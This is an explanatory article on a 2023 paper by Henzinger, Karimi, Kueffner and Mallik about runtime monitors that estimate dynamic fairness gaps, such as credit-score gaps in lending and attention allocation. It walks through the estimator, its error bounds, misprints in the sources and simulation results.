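# Runtime monitoring of dynamic fairness: the 2023 paper by Henzinger, Karimi, Kueffner and Mallik

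## What the paper measures: a gap between groups that decisions themselves can change

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) is a computer science paper about measuring how two groups of people fare under an automated decision-maker while it is in use. Thomas Henzinger, Mahyar Karimi, Konstantin Kueffner and Kaushik Mallik wrote it at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA). They study systems whose decisions change the people they decide about. When a bank grants a loan, for instance, it affects the borrower's credit score, which changes the population that later decisions will be about. The paper presents a program, called a monitor, that reads such decisions one at a time and after each one outputs a range for the current gap between the two groups.

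Henzinger and colleagues presented the work at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Chicago in June 2023. It applies runtime verification, a technique for checking a system by watching it run, without a model of its inner workings. Mallik, then a postdoctoral researcher at ISTA, called extending this technique to bias "a brand-new topic" in an interview with Könighofer (2023), *On Correct CPS Systems*.

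### From equal opportunity to delayed harm

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness tests a decision rule against a snapshot of the population. One standard test is equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Applied to loans, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to:

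P(loan | group A, would repay) = P(loan | group B, would repay)

If a bank lends to 80 of every 100 reliable borrowers in group A, it must lend to 80 of every 100 in group B. The rule sets no condition on people who would default. An older test, demographic parity, requires only that the two groups have the same overall acceptance rate. Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could pass this test by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Both tests are static. An auditor can compute them from a table of groups, decisions and outcomes, and neither accounts for how the decisions affect people afterwards.

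Those later effects can be large. A borrower who repays ends up with a better credit score and a borrower who defaults with a worse one. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out what this does to a group's average. In their model an applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), and higher scores go with higher probabilities. Their simulation adds 75 points for a repayment and takes off 150 for a default, so the expected change for someone who gets a loan is

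75 · ρ(x) − 150 · (1 − ρ(x)).

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The change in the group's average score is the sum of these expected changes over everyone in the group who receives a loan, weighted by how common each score is.

The bank's own cut-off is stricter. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. A bank that simply maximises profit therefore lends to people whose scores the loan should raise, and does not lower either group's average. Now suppose the bank must also equalise its acceptance rates. If the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population, the most profitable way to comply is to lend to the large group much as before and far more freely to the small one. Once enough of those extra loans go to people below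 the two-thirds mark, the points lost to defaults outweigh the points gained, and the small group's average score falls.

Liu and colleagues proved that equal acceptance rates and equal opportunity can each do this kind of harm. Using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they calculated that equal acceptance rates would lower the average score of Black borrowers if a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, but not if it cost ten times. Equal opportunity would not lower it in either case. The FAccT paper opens with a bank that follows equal opportunity and drives down the weaker group's scores, an outcome that Liu and colleagues proved possible but did not find in the 2003 data.

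Feedback can also work in favour of a fairness rule. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) looks for cases where a fairer lending policy gives the lender a lower loss than a less fair one, once each policy has changed its own pool of applicants. Suppose the fairness rule considers only the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. Then the lender gains from giving fairness enough weight whenever disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point bring it a lower loss after a loan than after a refusal. But if the loss counts prediction errors, the lender may gain because applicants become less creditworthy and therefore easier to classify.

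So the same constraint can help or hurt a group, depending on repayment rates, group sizes and how scores respond. The paper calls fairness dynamic when it is judged by what happens to the population as decisions accumulate. Besides lending, Henzinger and colleagues point to voice assistants that understand native speakers better than others. If dissatisfied non-native speakers stop using the service, a larger share of its data comes from native speakers, and the service gets worse for the non-native speakers who remain. Designers need a good model of how people will react to predict such feedback loops, and the monitor is for cases where they don't have one.

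### Events, scores and the gap

The paper uses "agent" for the decision-maker and "environment" for the population it decides about. At each step t the environment presents one individual, and the step produces an event with four entries:

- the group Gₜ, which is A or B;
- the feature Xₜ, a single number such as a credit score;
- the agent's action Yₜ, such as granting or refusing a loan;
- the individual's reaction Zₜ, such as repaying or defaulting.

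The model puts the loan and its repayment in the same step, although in practice repayment comes later. The monitor observes one long sequence of these events and cannot restart the bank to observe another.

In the lending example, credit scores are whole numbers from 0 up to some maximum, and each applicant is drawn at random from the whole population. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A one-point change in one person's score moves the group's average by one divided by the size of the group, so a single repayment in a group of 1,000 raises the average by 0.001. The change function, Δ, converts each event into the resulting change in the group's average. A group's net shift is the running total of these values.

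Take two groups of 1,000 people each and scores from 0 to 10. Five invented events would then give these entries:

| Step | Group | Score | Decision | Reaction | Δ | Net shift, A | Net shift, B | Gap (A − B) since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7 | granted | repaid | +0.001 | +0.001 | 0 | +0.001 |
| 2 | B | 4 | granted | defaulted | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.002 |
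| 3 | B | 3 | refused | none | 0 | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| 4 | A | 10 | granted | repaid | 0 | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| 5 | B | 6 | granted | repaid | +0.001 | +0.001 | 0 | +0.001 |

The fourth event changes nothing because the borrower already has the top score. Stated generally, for the group that the event concerns,

expected feature at step t + 1 = expected feature at step t + Δ(event t),

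where each expectation takes account of everything observed before that step.

Liu and colleagues also use the symbol Δ, but their Δ(x) forecasts, before the loan is made, how an applicant's score will change on average. Computing it requires the probability of repayment. The monitor applies its Δ after the outcome is known, so it needs the rule for adding and removing points but no estimate of how likely anyone was to repay. Not needing that estimate explains much of the monitor's appeal.

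The definition uses a well-being function f, chosen to suit the application, which turns each event into a number for how well the affected person or place is doing. For the bank, f returns the credit score. In the paper's other example, an allocator divides limited attention among places where incidents occur. Here f concerns the share of incidents discovered, which depends on the allocator's action as well as on the feature.

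The fairness gap φ compares the two groups' expected well-being at the present step:

φₜ = E[f | group A, history] − E[f | group B, history]

"History" here means all earlier events plus the current action and reaction. It excludes the current individual's feature, because including it would reduce the group's expectation to one person's result. When f is the credit score and applicants are drawn at random, φ is the average score in group A minus the average in group B. If the averages are 6.2 and 5.7, φ is 0.5. A value of zero means the two averages are equal.

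φ describes the present, so it can differ from a verdict on the whole run so far. *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective* (2025) illustrates the distinction with a series of coin tosses in which the coin's bias may change. "Fairness" could refer to the average outcome of the tosses, the average bias of the coins, or the bias of the latest coin. The fairness gap is of the last kind, so a bank that has narrowed a wide gap is judged by its current gap.

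It also measures the state of the population rather than the bank's conduct. A gap of 0.5 may predate the bank's first loan, and any growth since then reflects both whom the bank chose and who repaid. A bank could satisfy equal opportunity in every decision while φ grew, or discriminate openly while φ shrank. Checking whether the bank treats equally reliable applicants alike would still require a static test.

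Jabbari and Wang (2026) use the same quantity as a target in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They count a selection policy as fair if the groups' mean scores differ by no more than a chosen amount after the policy has acted. They design the policy to meet this constraint, using known score distributions and success probabilities. Henzinger and colleagues instead measure the difference under whatever policy the bank follows.

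### What the method assumes

The monitor needs to observe the group, feature, action and reaction in every event, without noise or gaps. It also needs the change function, which for the bank means the size of each group and how many points a repayment or default is worth.

The feature must also have a finite expected size, and its deviations from its mean must be sub-exponential, meaning that very large deviations become rare at least as fast as they do under an exponential distribution. The monitor takes as input the parameters that specify how fast. Credit scores meet both conditions because they have a fixed minimum and maximum.

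The monitor does not need access to the agent's policy, and the bank may retrain its model halfway through the run. It also does not need a forecast of who will apply for loans or repay them. It does not need to be given the groups' average scores at the start, but it does have to estimate them. They are the only thing it has to estimate, because if it knew them, it could add each group's net shift and compute φ exactly. The starting averages alone would not be enough to predict later values of φ, which also depend on loans and repayments that have yet to happen.

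As Henzinger and colleagues say, this makes no assumptions about the policies of the agent or of the people it decides about. But the change function is a substantial assumption about the world, because it implies that nothing outside the recorded events moves a group's average by an unknown amount.

### One class of properties, and a language for others

The definition of φ lets f vary, but φ is always an expected value for one group minus an expected value for the other. The authors call these "time-varying social fairness properties". This class excludes, for example, any criterion that divides one group's rate by the other's. The paper does not provide a monitor for every property in the class. It gives a general method for estimating a group's expected feature, but the step from there to expected well-being depends on f, and the authors work it out separately for lending and for attention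 allocation. The method does not yet handle settings with partial or noisy observations, such as college admission, which the authors give as an example.

A month after the Chicago conference, the same four authors presented a companion paper in Paris, at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). *Monitoring algorithmic fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) does provide a specification language, a notation in which users can write the criterion they want the monitor to estimate. The paper treats the system as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next move depends only on the present state. A loan application might move from "applicant from group A" to "granted" or "refused", and from "granted" to "repaid" or "defaulted".

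Criteria in this language are arithmetic expressions over the transition probabilities. Demographic parity is the probability of moving from "applicant from group A" to "granted", minus the corresponding probability for group B. Disparate impact, another common criterion, is the ratio of the two. Users can also express equal opportunity if they supply each group's overall repayment rate. The monitor estimates the transition probabilities from how often each transition occurs.

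This flexibility depends on the probabilities staying fixed throughout the run. If the bank retrains its model, or if its loans change who can repay, the counts mix old behaviour with new. The two papers therefore address different settings, but they overlap when nothing changes. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) extended the language, and one of their examples uses it to express the gap in average credit scores, the same φ as in the lending case, for a population whose scores do not respond to the loans.

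## What is proved: estimating a moving average from a single run

When loans change the population, a plain average of the scores seen so far mixes old levels with new ones. Henzinger and colleagues use a puzzle about a coin to explain how to avoid this.

### A coin that drifts

The coin has an unknown probability p₁ of landing heads on the first toss. The paper calls the probability of heads the coin's bias, so a fair coin has a bias of 0.5. The bias rises by a known amount ε after each head and falls by ε after each tail. The problem is to work out the current bias from the tosses so far.

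If ε were zero, the share of heads would be a good estimate. With ε above zero, each toss in effect comes from a different coin, and nobody gets to toss the same coin many times. But the differences between these coins are known. If the bias has risen by 0.02 since the start, the next toss lands heads with probability p₁ + 0.02, and subtracting 0.02 from the outcome gives a number whose expected value is p₁. After this correction every toss estimates the same quantity, so the corrected values can go into one average:

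estimated starting bias = (1/t) · Σ (xₛ − dₛ), summed over tosses s = 1 to t

estimated current bias = estimated starting bias + dₜ

Here xₛ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and dₛ is the net shift just before toss s. With ε = 0.01 and the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads, the calculation runs as follows:

| Toss | Outcome | Net shift before toss | Corrected value | Estimated starting bias | Estimated current bias |
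|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.657 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Some of these numbers, such as −0.02 and 1.005, cannot be probabilities. This is not a problem, because the method uses only the average of many corrected values.

The plain share of heads after four tosses is also 0.75, but only because the average of the four net shifts happens to equal the latest one. If the fifth toss is heads, the share of heads is 0.8 but the estimated current bias is 0.808. The share of heads estimates the average bias over the whole run, so it lags behind the current bias when the bias keeps moving in one direction.

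The starting bias is the only unknown, and every toss, however late, carries information about it, so the estimate can keep improving even as the bias changes.

The puzzle assumes that the bias never reaches 0 or 1, where the rule for changing it would no longer work. A bias that moves by a fixed step after every toss must eventually reach 0 or 1, so the puzzle covers only short runs. Average credit scores don't have this problem, because Δ is zero when someone with the top score repays or someone with the bottom score defaults.

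### From tosses to features

The same formulas apply to people when a person's feature replaces the outcome of a toss, the group's expected feature replaces the coin's bias, and Δ replaces the step of ±ε. For example, in the five invented loan events of the previous section, group A supplied two scores, 7 and 10, with a net shift of 0.001 before the second. The corrected scores are 7 and 9.999, so the estimated starting average is 8.4995. Adding the shift gives an estimated current average of 8.5005. Both averages are estimated from only two people, although the shift itself is exact.

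Henzinger and colleagues turn the formula into a short program, Algorithm 1, which they name ExpEstimator. It stores the change function, the permitted error probability δ and two parameters for the spread of the feature. It also keeps a count t, an estimate Ê₁ of the starting level and the net shift d, all of which begin at zero. For each new event with feature x, the program does the following:

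1. Add one to t.
2. Subtract d from x and include the result in the running average: Ê₁ ← ((t − 1) · Ê₁ + (x − d)) / t.
3. Add the net shift back to get the current level: Ê ← Ê₁ + d.
4. Update the net shift for the next event: d ← d + Δ(event).
5. Compute the error bound r from t, δ and the two spread parameters.
6. Output the interval from Ê − r to Ê + r.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because the interval is for the average as it stood when the current person was drawn. That person's repayment or default counts only from the next event. The program doesn't store past events, so its memory use and its work per event stay constant however long the run is.

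Step 2 above corrects a misprint. Both the conference version and the longer version of the paper print Ê instead of Ê₁ on the right-hand side, so the printed formula averages estimates of the current level and then adds the net shift again. On the four tosses it gives 0.77 instead of 0.75. If the net shift settled at 0.1, the error would grow by about 0.05 with every event. The intervals in the paper's simulations follow the true values, so the simulation code probably uses the correct formula.

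The full monitor runs one copy of this program for each group. Each copy counts only its own group's events, so a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants reaches a given t after about 10t applications in total.

### How far off the estimate can be

Textbook results such as Hoeffding's inequality limit how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. They don't apply directly here, because each draw can affect later ones. Heads makes heads more likely on the next toss, and a repaid loan changes the distribution of scores from which the next applicant is drawn. Subtracting the net shift gives all the corrected values the same expectation, but it doesn't make them independent. For instance, the spread of a toss still depends on the current bias, which depends on earlier tosses.

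The proof therefore uses a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves this way. Henzinger and colleagues fix a final time t and consider, after each event, the best forecast of what Ê₁ will be at time t. This forecast equals the true starting level before any events and the estimate after the last one, so the error of the estimate is the net change in the forecast.

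Each event moves the forecast only a little. Ê₁ is an average of t corrected values, and before event s the forecast puts the corrected value for that event at the starting level. Once the event has happened, the observed value takes its place. The forecasts for later corrected values stay where they were: the event may have moved the population, but the correction takes that movement out again. The forecast therefore changes by

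(Xₛ − expected value of Xₛ given the history) / t.

Suppose the coin in the table really started with a bias of 0.6. The biases at the four tosses were then 0.6, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.61. The first heads was 0.4 above its expected value, which moves the forecast up by 0.4/4 = 0.1. The next three tosses move it by +0.0975, −0.155 and +0.0975. Starting from 0.6, the forecast ends at 0.74, exactly the estimate in the table. (The appendix of the longer version adds the net shift at one point in this argument where it should subtract it, but the step it arrives at is correct.)

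What remains is to show that many small steps, each zero on average, rarely add up to a large distance. An Azuma-style inequality does this for martingales, much as Hoeffding's does for independent draws. It requires some control over the size of the steps, which comes from the assumption that the feature is sub-exponential. With μ for the expected value of X given the history, this means that

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) whenever |λ| < 1/ν.

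The parameter σ² measures spread and is never smaller than the variance. The parameter ν allows for occasional very large values, and for a feature with a fixed minimum and maximum it can be zero. The inequality then limits the chance of an error of size r or more to

2 · exp(−min{t·r²/(2σ²), t·r/(2ν)}).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives the paper's main result, Theorem 3.3. At every time t, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of the group's expected feature is off by no more than

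max{ √((2σ²/t) · log(2/δ)), (2ν/t) · log(2/δ) },

where log is the natural logarithm.

When the first term is larger, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many events. For a coin, σ² is 1/4 and ν is zero, so a 95% interval has a half-width of 0.68 after four tosses (too wide to be useful), 0.14 after 100 and 0.07 after 400. The second term shrinks faster and matters only until t passes 2ν²·log(2/δ)/σ². For the attention-allocation example, the authors model incident counts with a Poisson distribution, which has σ² = 2 and ν = 2 when the mean is one. The first term then becomes larger at the 15th observation.

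For the coin, the bound simplifies to √(log(2/δ)/(2t)), which is Hoeffding's bound for a coin whose bias never changes. So if Δ is right, a moving bias can be estimated as precisely as a fixed one. The bound does not account for errors in Δ. If the true shift exceeds the recorded one by a gap that grows steadily to 0.1, the estimate ends up about 0.05 too low, while the interval keeps narrowing around it.

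### A slip over "unbiased"

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value equals the quantity it estimates. Henzinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires this equality to hold for every possible history up to the previous event. Even an ordinary average fails that test, because early results stay in the average and only later data can dilute them. If a fair coin lands heads on the first toss, the expected share of heads after the second toss is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, although the probability of heads is still 0.5.

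The paper's estimator fails the strict definition for the same reason. The paper does prove that Ê₁ is unbiased on average over all possible runs, which is enough for Theorem 3.3. The true and estimated current levels each equal the corresponding starting level plus the same net shift. The shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the error in the current level equals the error in the starting level, which the martingale argument bounds. The slip still affects how to read the guarantee, because the probability 1 − δ refers to all possible runs and can be lower among runs that began with a misleading streak.

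### Right at each step, or right at every step

Theorem 3.3 gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning that at any single time chosen in advance, the interval is wrong with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a run of 1,000 intervals could contain 50 wrong ones on average. These would tend to cluster, since neighbouring intervals share nearly all their data.

Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, simulated the effect of checking such intervals repeatedly. In each of hundreds of simulations, they estimated a treatment effect whose true value was 0.4 from a sample that grew to 10,000 people. With ordinary 90% intervals, the chance that at least one interval so far had missed the true value started at 10% and climbed quickly.

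Filip Cano, Thomas Henzinger and Konstantin Kueffner write in their survey *Algorithmic Fairness* that a pointwise monitor will almost surely err at some step of an endless run. This is true for intervals that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, as long as the feature keeps varying. By a classical theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of a running average keeps returning to a size proportional to √(log log t / t). That size eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√t, though this can take a very long time because log log t grows so slowly. The survey's claim doesn't follow from the pointwise guarantee alone, because a monitor that never errs would also satisfy that guarantee.

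The difference matters most when one interval can trigger an action. Suppose a regulator intervenes the first time the whole interval for the gap lies above some limit. The timing then depends on the data, and the estimate at that moment tends to be unusually high. The pointwise guarantee doesn't cover a moment picked in this way.

A uniform guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value at every step of the run. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, showed that this is equivalent to the interval containing the true value with probability at least 1 − δ at any stopping time, whatever rule decides when to stop. Under this guarantee, if the true gap never passes the regulator's limit, the chance of a false alarm over the entire run is at most δ.

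The 2023 paper does not offer this. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger and colleagues built uniform monitors for systems with fixed probabilities and noted that their earlier work on changing populations had only pointwise ones. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner go further in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They restate the 2023 result under the name "additive dynamics", for a coin whose bias changes by a known function of each outcome, and count it as solved for both guarantees. They describe the error bounds only as similar to those for a fixed coin, and print both of these:

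pointwise: √( log(2/δ) / (2t) )

uniform: √( 1.1 · (2·log(π·log(t)/√6) + log(2/δ)) / t )

(Their restatement has misprints of its own. The update of the running average lacks the division by t, and the output includes the shift from the latest toss, so it estimates the bias of the next one. On the four tosses that would be 0.76.)

Both formulas apply to the moving coin. Each corrected toss differs from the starting bias by an amount that is zero on average and has the same limited range as for a fixed coin. The results of Howard and colleagues cover such differences because they require neither independence nor a common mean.

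There is also a cruder route that uses nothing beyond the 2023 theorem. Because Theorem 3.3 holds for any δ, the monitor can use a smaller value at each step, namely 6δ/(π²t²). These values add up to δ over an endless run, so the chance of ever being wrong is at most δ. The survey uses the same device for another class of systems. With δ = 0.05, the half-widths after 1,000 tosses compare as follows:

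| Guarantee | Bound | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Theorem 3.3 | 0.043 |
| Uniform | Theorem 3.3 with a shrinking δ | 0.095 |
| Uniform | Formula in *Algorithmic Fairness* | 0.094 |
| Uniform | Formula of Howard and colleagues, scaled to a coin | 0.065 |

The survey's formula makes the interval more than twice as wide as the pointwise one, and at this length of run it hardly improves on the crude method. The formula of Howard and colleagues makes the interval about one and a half times as wide. A uniform monitor using that formula needs about 2,340 tosses to reach the precision that a pointwise monitor has after 1,000. For a bank with a steady flow of applicants, the extra data seems a modest requirement for an alarm that can be trusted whenever it goes off.

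Part of the intervals' width comes from requiring them to hold indefinitely, which a monitor that runs for a fixed period doesn't need. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs narrower intervals that are valid at every step from a starting sample size m up to a chosen multiple of m. The method also covers martingale-dependent data, so it could suit an audit with a known end date. But its coverage is only approximate and improves as m grows, whereas Henzinger and colleagues chose bounds that hold exactly at every sample size.

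## What the simulations show: lending and attention allocation

Theorem 3.3 bounds the error for one group's average feature, but a fairness gap compares two groups, so Henzinger and colleagues work out the remaining steps for their two examples, lending and attention allocation. They ran a monitor for each on simulated data so that they could compare its output with the true gap, which the simulator records.

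The data came from ml-fairness-gym, a free simulator that Google introduced in February 2020. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) gives two reasons for testing decision rules in a simulator instead of on fixed records. A bank's records show repayment only for people who received a loan, so they may leave out everyone the bank refused. Fixed records also can't show how a new policy will change who applies later and with what scores. In the simulator, a programmed bank receives an applicant's score and group and decides whether to lend. The simulator then determines whether the applicant repays, adjusts the score and presents the next applicant.

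Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues used this tool in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) to study three known problems over many steps: lending, college admissions and attention allocation. Henzinger and colleagues reused the lending and attention allocation problems.

### Two banks and a credit gap

As in the earlier lending example, scores run from 0 to a maximum, c_max, and one loan moves the average score of a group of N people by at most 1/N. The monitor computes the lowest possible gap as the bottom of group A's interval minus the top of group B's, and the highest as the top of A's minus the bottom of B's. This range is certain to be right only if both group intervals are. The monitor therefore gives each estimator an error probability of δ/2, which keeps the chance that either is wrong to at most δ.

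As an illustration, take scores from 0 to 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 applications from each group. The paper sets the spread parameter σ² to c_max², here 100, and ν to zero. Each group's average then has an error bound of

√((2 · 100 / 10,000) · log(2 / 0.025)) ≈ 0.30

and the gap has one of about 0.59. If the estimated averages are 6.2 and 5.7, the interval for the gap runs from −0.09 to 1.09. After 20,000 applications, the monitor still could not establish which group is ahead.

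Much of this width is unnecessary. For a variable with a range of c_max, the standard choice of σ² is c_max²/4, which halves both bounds, to 0.15 and 0.30. The interval in the example then runs from 0.20 to 0.80, so group A is clearly ahead. Henzinger and colleagues also mention treating the two groups as independent, so that their errors partly cancel. Together, the two changes reduce the bound for the gap to 0.19. The groups are not independent if the bank sets their cut-offs jointly, as an equal-opportunity bank does. But applying the martingale argument directly to the difference gives the same bound without assuming independence.

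The correction for moving scores matters more in smaller groups. In a group of a million people, 10,000 loans can move the average score by at most 0.01, so a plain average of the observed scores would do nearly as well. In a group of 1,000, the same number of loans could move it by several points.

The experiment compared a bank that maximised its own reward with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity in each round of decisions. It tested both at three levels of initial inequality between the groups. Henzinger and colleagues report that the monitor's interval matched the true gap at every step. An update took 3 microseconds on average, so the monitor would be fast enough even for a very large lender.

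Intervals this wide should almost never miss, so the match is less impressive than it looks. With σ² four times larger than necessary, the chance that one group's interval is wrong at a given step is at most 2/80⁴, or about one in 20 million, while the monitor allows one in 40. The plots are good evidence that the estimator and the change function work together as intended, but they can't show whether a tighter 95% interval would miss about as often as it should.

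### Which bank was fairer

In the long run, the reward-maximising bank became fairer than the equal-opportunity bank, judged by the gap in average scores, as D'Amour and colleagues had already found. Srinivasan explains that the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the reward-maximising bank would have. The extra loans led to more defaults, and the group's scores fell further behind. So in this simulation equal opportunity caused the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues proved possible but did not find in the 2003 credit scores.

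Comparing the banks hardly requires the monitor's statistics, because the two net shifts already give the exact change in the gap since the start. If both banks begin with the same population, the bank where A's shift minus B's has grown less has done more to narrow A's lead. The net shifts are also enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether a bank is making an existing gap worse. The intervals become important when the size of the gap matters, for instance because a rule sets a maximum.

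Srinivasan points out that the disadvantaged group received significantly more loans from the equal-opportunity bank than from the reward-maximising bank. Someone who judges the group's welfare by access to credit could therefore prefer the equal-opportunity bank, even though it widened the score gap.

The monitor could not count this benefit even with a different well-being function, because the fairness gap φ compares the groups' expected well-being with the current decision held fixed. For example, if f were 1 for a granted loan and 0 for a refusal, both groups would get the same value at every step and φ would always be zero. Measuring access to loans requires acceptance rates, which the companion paper's monitors can estimate if the bank's behaviour stays fixed.

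Equal opportunity is also hard to interpret over a long run because, as Srinivasan reports, a bank can satisfy it at every step and still violate it in total. Suppose a bank accepts 90% of reliable applicants from each group in a good year and 50% in a bad year. In group A, 900 reliable people apply in the good year and 100 in the bad one. In group B, 100 apply in the good year and 900 in the bad one. Over both years, the bank accepts 86% of reliable applicants in group A and 54% in group B. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

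Later simulation studies have used several measures together. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) rebuilds the simulator on newer software, and its measures include the number of loans to each group and the share of reliable applicants accepted over the whole run. Outside a simulator, nobody can compute that share directly, because a lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem using a simulated bank and scores from 1 to 10. The score gap can be computed without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, because the monitor receives their scores, and under the lending rules a refusal leaves those scores unchanged.

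### Dividing attention between places

In the second case, an allocator divides K units of attention among L locations at each step. Henzinger and colleagues mention child services and pest control as real examples. The allocator can discover one incident with each unit. The monitor compares two of the locations, A and B.

The number of incidents at a location is X + 1, where X follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events with an average rate λ. Adding one ensures there is always an incident, because the share discovered would be undefined if there were none. Attention also deters incidents. If a location gets no attention, its rate rises by γ for the next step, and if it gets y units, its rate falls by γ · y. (The paper describes the rate as inversely proportional to attention, but the formula subtracts.) The monitor is given γ and has to estimate λ.

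What matters for fairness is the discovery probability, the expected share of incidents that the allocator finds. With y units and X + 1 incidents, the share is 1 if there are enough units and y/(X + 1) if there are not. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives the paper's formula (8):

η(y, λ) = e^(−λ) · Σ (λᵏ/k!) · (1 − y/(k + 1)) + (y/λ) · (1 − e^(−λ)), summed over k = 0 to y − 1

The last term is the average of y/(X + 1) over all possible values of X. This ratio exceeds 1 when there are more units than incidents, although no one can discover more than everything. The sum corrects for that by replacing the ratio with 1 whenever X is below y. Some values are:

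| Units of attention | Discovery probability at rate 1 | Discovery probability at rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.891 |

For a fixed amount of attention, a higher rate means a lower discovery probability. The monitor can therefore convert an interval for the rate into one for the discovery probability by putting both ends into the formula and swapping them. If location A gets two units of attention, location B gets one, and both rates lie between 1 and 2, then the discovery probability is between 0.729 and 0.896 at A and between 0.432 and 0.632 at B. The gap is between 0.10 and 0.46, so incidents at A are more likely to be discovered, even though either location could have the higher rate. With δ = 0.05 and a known upper limit of 2 on the rates, the monitor needs about 140 steps to estimate each rate to within 0.5.

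This gap can change sharply from one step to the next because it depends on the current allocation. If the allocator gives A one unit and B two at the next step, the interval becomes roughly −0.46 to −0.10. An allocator that alternates between these two choices treats the locations evenly over time, yet the monitor would report a bias at every step, first towards A and then towards B. For attention, an average over recent steps would often be more sensible than the latest value.

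### A faulty lemma and a correct theorem

Swapping the ends of the interval is valid only if formula (8) always falls as the rate rises. The appendix of the longer version contains an attempted proof that splits the formula into two terms and treats each separately. Lemma B.4, which states that the term with the sum falls, is false. With y = 2, the sum has only one non-zero entry and the term equals −e^(−λ), which rises from −0.368 at rate 1 to −0.135 at rate 2. The term also rises with the rate for every larger y, and it is always zero for y = 1. The lemma's proof goes wrong at the end, where it multiplies two negative numbers by different positive factors and assumes that their order stays the same.

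The theorem that depends on the lemma is still true, and the monitor needs no change. A short proof avoids splitting the formula. A Poisson count with rate 2 has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Poisson counts with rate 1, so raising the rate amounts to adding incidents. Extra incidents never increase the share that a fixed number of units can discover, and sometimes reduce it, so the expected share falls. In the conference version, Henzinger and colleagues leave out all the proofs and state only that the formula is decreasing, which is correct.

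### Three allocators

Henzinger and colleagues tested three policies. A uniform allocator distributes attention at random, without regard to how many incidents occur. A greedy one estimates the rates and tries to miss as few incidents as possible. The third is greedy but must also meet a fairness condition, with a parameter α of 0.75 that the paper does not explain. They ran each policy in three settings:

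| Locations (L) | Units of attention (K) | Change parameter (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 |

In the first setting γ is zero, so the rates never change and it serves as a static baseline for the other two. Henzinger and colleagues report that the monitor tracked the bias in all three settings. They do not discuss which policy was fairest. Each update took 28 microseconds on average, about nine times as long as in the lending case, probably because the monitor updates both estimators at every step and evaluates formula (8) four times.

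The moving settings can't run forever. With five locations and all six units in use, the sum of the rates falls by at least 0.005 per step, however the allocator distributes the units. If the rates start at an average of 1.5, at least one must reach zero within 1,500 steps. The change function is wrong from then on, since a rate can't be negative. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the run ends before this happens. The monitor could check this assumption by tracking what the rate would be if it had started at its lowest permitted value, but the printed algorithm omits the check.

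A more serious problem for real use is that the monitor needs the total number of incidents at each location, including those nobody discovered. The simulator supplies this number, but a child-protection agency does not know how many cases it missed. It might get a full count later or estimate one from a survey, but the monitor's proof does not cover late or noisy data. The bank doesn't have this problem because it sees every applicant's score before it decides.

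### What simulated data leave untested

Google's guide to the code, *Environments*, describes the simulated settings as "stylized toy examples" and warns that good performance in them is not enough to certify a system for real use. This caution applies to the monitor as well as to the banks and allocators it watches. Henzinger and colleagues used no real lending data and present their results as plots, without a table of how often the intervals missed the true value.

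The larger limitation is that the monitor is given the simulator's own change function, Δ. In the simulation, a default lowers a score by exactly one point, and nothing outside the recorded loans affects the score. The monitor's success shows that the estimator works when Δ is correct, which the theorem already implies. It does not show whether anyone could write down a correct Δ for real borrowers.

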